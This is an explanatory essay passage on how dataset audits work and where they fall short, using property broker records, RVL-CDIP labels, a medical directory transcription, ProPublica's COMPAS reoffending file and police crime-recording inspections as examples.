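An audit can mislead if its reference contains errors. Cook County's data could contain mistakes that the brokers had corrected, so Smith and colleagues checked the deeds for a random 2% of the sales on which a broker and the county disagreed. The deed supported the county in 33 of 37 disagreements with Cotality and 36 of 37 with ATTOM. The samples are small, and the Cotality result is compatible with a true share from about 75% to 96%, but they are enough to show that the brokers were wrong in most of the disagreements.

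In one of the ATTOM cases, the county had entered the mortgage amount instead of the sale price. In two others, the county had corrected the price but ATTOM still had the original, just as legal datasets can keep wording that a corrigendum has replaced. The team did not look up deeds for sales on which the broker and county agreed. Since the brokers start from county records, a county error could appear in both sources, and the audit would count the wrong price as correct.

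Larson and Leach had no reference to audit against because the makers of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of its 16 document types. They wrote their own definitions and acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Their error rate therefore measures how often the dataset's labels differ from those definitions.

Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) also measured agreement in *The American Medical Directory Panel*. They used software to extract the entries for about 140,000 doctors from the 1912 edition of a printed American directory and about 150,000 from the 1921 edition. Their reference was a manual transcription that two typists made independently and a third person reconciled. The best single method, a set of text-processing rules that AI coding agents wrote, recovered about 97% of the typists' entries.

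Dahl and colleagues do not call this figure accuracy, because nobody knows how many mistakes the typists made. If the software is wrong with probability e_m and the reference with probability e_r, and the two err independently and never in the same way, then

agreement = (1 − e_m)(1 − e_r)

Suppose the software's transcription matches the typists' reference transcription on 95% of entries. If the reference is perfect, the software is wrong on 5% of entries. If the reference is wrong on 3%, and the two rarely err on the same entries, the software is wrong on only about 2%, which makes it more accurate than the typists. That is possible here because the typists worked from poorer scans.

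The formula fails when the typists and the software make the same mistake. If both read a smudged 1 as a 7, the comparison counts the entry as correct. If both overlook an entry, the comparison doesn't count it. Several of the extraction methods also started from the same machine-read text, so their agreement is weak evidence, as it was with the two property brokers. Dahl and colleagues plan to settle the disagreements by examining the original pages. Checking some of the agreements as well would reveal shared errors.

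### The COMPAS reoffending file

An auditor can sometimes find a serious fault in a dataset without checking it against an outside source. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The journalists obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them with later arrests, and published the data. Researchers have since used the data in many studies of algorithmic fairness.

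One of ProPublica's COMPAS files covers 7,214 people and is meant for studying who was arrested again within two years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) counted these people by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica's arrest data ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Yet the file contained 998 people screened after that date, all of whom had been arrested again.

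ProPublica had kept everyone with two years of follow-up, but also people with less follow-up if they were arrested again within two years. For example, of two people screened in June 2014, too late for two years of follow-up, the file includes one who was arrested again that August and omits one who was not. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Comparing entries with court records would not have revealed this error in coverage, because each person's entry could be accurate.

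The error affected some fairness results and not others. ProPublica's best-known finding was that COMPAS wrongly rated 44.8% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Those figures are the same in the corrected file because they cover only people who were not arrested again, whom ProPublica had selected properly. But the share of all medium- and high-risk defendants who reoffended drops from 61% to 52%. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, had used ProPublica's data and that type of measure to defend the program, and had not noticed the error.

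Barenstein thought the error might have limited practical importance, since Northpointe had not built COMPAS from this file. It matters more to anyone who trains a new model on the file, because that model would overstate the probability of re-arrest by about nine percentage points on average, even if it ranked people correctly.

### What comparison with a source cannot detect

Correcting the file gives a better estimate of how many people police arrested again, but it doesn't make re-arrest a good measure of crime. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a quantity captures the concept a researcher cares about, from observational validity, which is whether that quantity is measured correctly. Comparing a dataset with its source tests only observational validity, so a stand-in label can pass even if it captures the concept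 poorly.

Comparing a dataset with its source also won't catch slanted wording that was already in the source. If a doctor wrote that a patient "insists" the pain is severe, an auditor will find "insists" in both the dataset and the hospital's chart and record a match. A recording of the visit would show whether the doctor reported the patient's words correctly, but not whether the doubt implied by "insists" was fair.

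Anything nobody recorded is missing from both the source and the dataset. Dahl and colleagues note that the 1906 edition of the medical directory probably undercounted Black doctors, and a flawless transcription of it would have the same gap.

Auditors can get closer to the event by choosing an earlier record as the reference. Police forces in England and Wales log the incidents that people report and then decide which to record as crimes. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*, inspectors sample the logged incidents and check whether the force recorded a crime when it should have. The police inspectorate, HMIC, reported in *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes in a sample of more than 8,000 reports, equivalent to over 800,000 crimes a year. An audit that started from the crime database could not have found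 these missing crimes. This method still misses crimes that victims never reported.

### Access, and what followed

Smith and colleagues concentrated on Cook County because it publishes unusually complete property data, while most American jurisdictions offer nothing comparable for download. They also needed access to both brokers' files. Barenstein needed no special access because ProPublica had put its data online. Usually only the institution, its contractors or an official inspector can audit hospital notes and welfare files.

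The people in the records have little power to correct them. Californians can require a data broker to fix an error, but they must first know that the broker has a record of them and that it is wrong. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the brokers registered in California did not answer such requests.

Users may keep relying on faulty data after the error is reported. *Exploring Equality* (2025) still describes the COMPAS file as containing 7,214 defendants, six years after Barenstein's paper. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses 5,278 Black and white defendants, of whom 47.1% reoffended. Barenstein's corrected rates were 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, so the combined rate could not exceed 43%. The 2026 paper also applies some of ProPublica's other filters, but these are unlikely to explain the difference, so most or all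 of the 998 people are probably still in its data.

Larson and Leach released corrected labels for RVL-CDIP, along with a version that replaces sensitive personal data, including 2,342 Social Security numbers, with invented details. The original collection is still in circulation. They found that for 26 of 34 papers reporting scores on RVL-CDIP, recalculating the score with the corrected labels would require retraining the model. Smith and colleagues worried that their audit might be free labour for the brokers, who could quietly repair the faults.

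The police inspectors had more success. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published by the inspectorate now called HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5% in 2014. For violent crime, the share rose from 66.9% to 93.6%. The inspectors graded each force publicly. In the latest round they rated four forces inadequate, audited them again, and found that all four had improved. Changes to the recording rules also contributed, so the audits explain only part of the rise.

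The improvement was uneven. Among cases that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person, officers had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes involved. Inspectors also found that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, some of them entered "just in case". A force worried about missing crimes may start adding false ones, so an auditor needs to measure both omissions and false entries.
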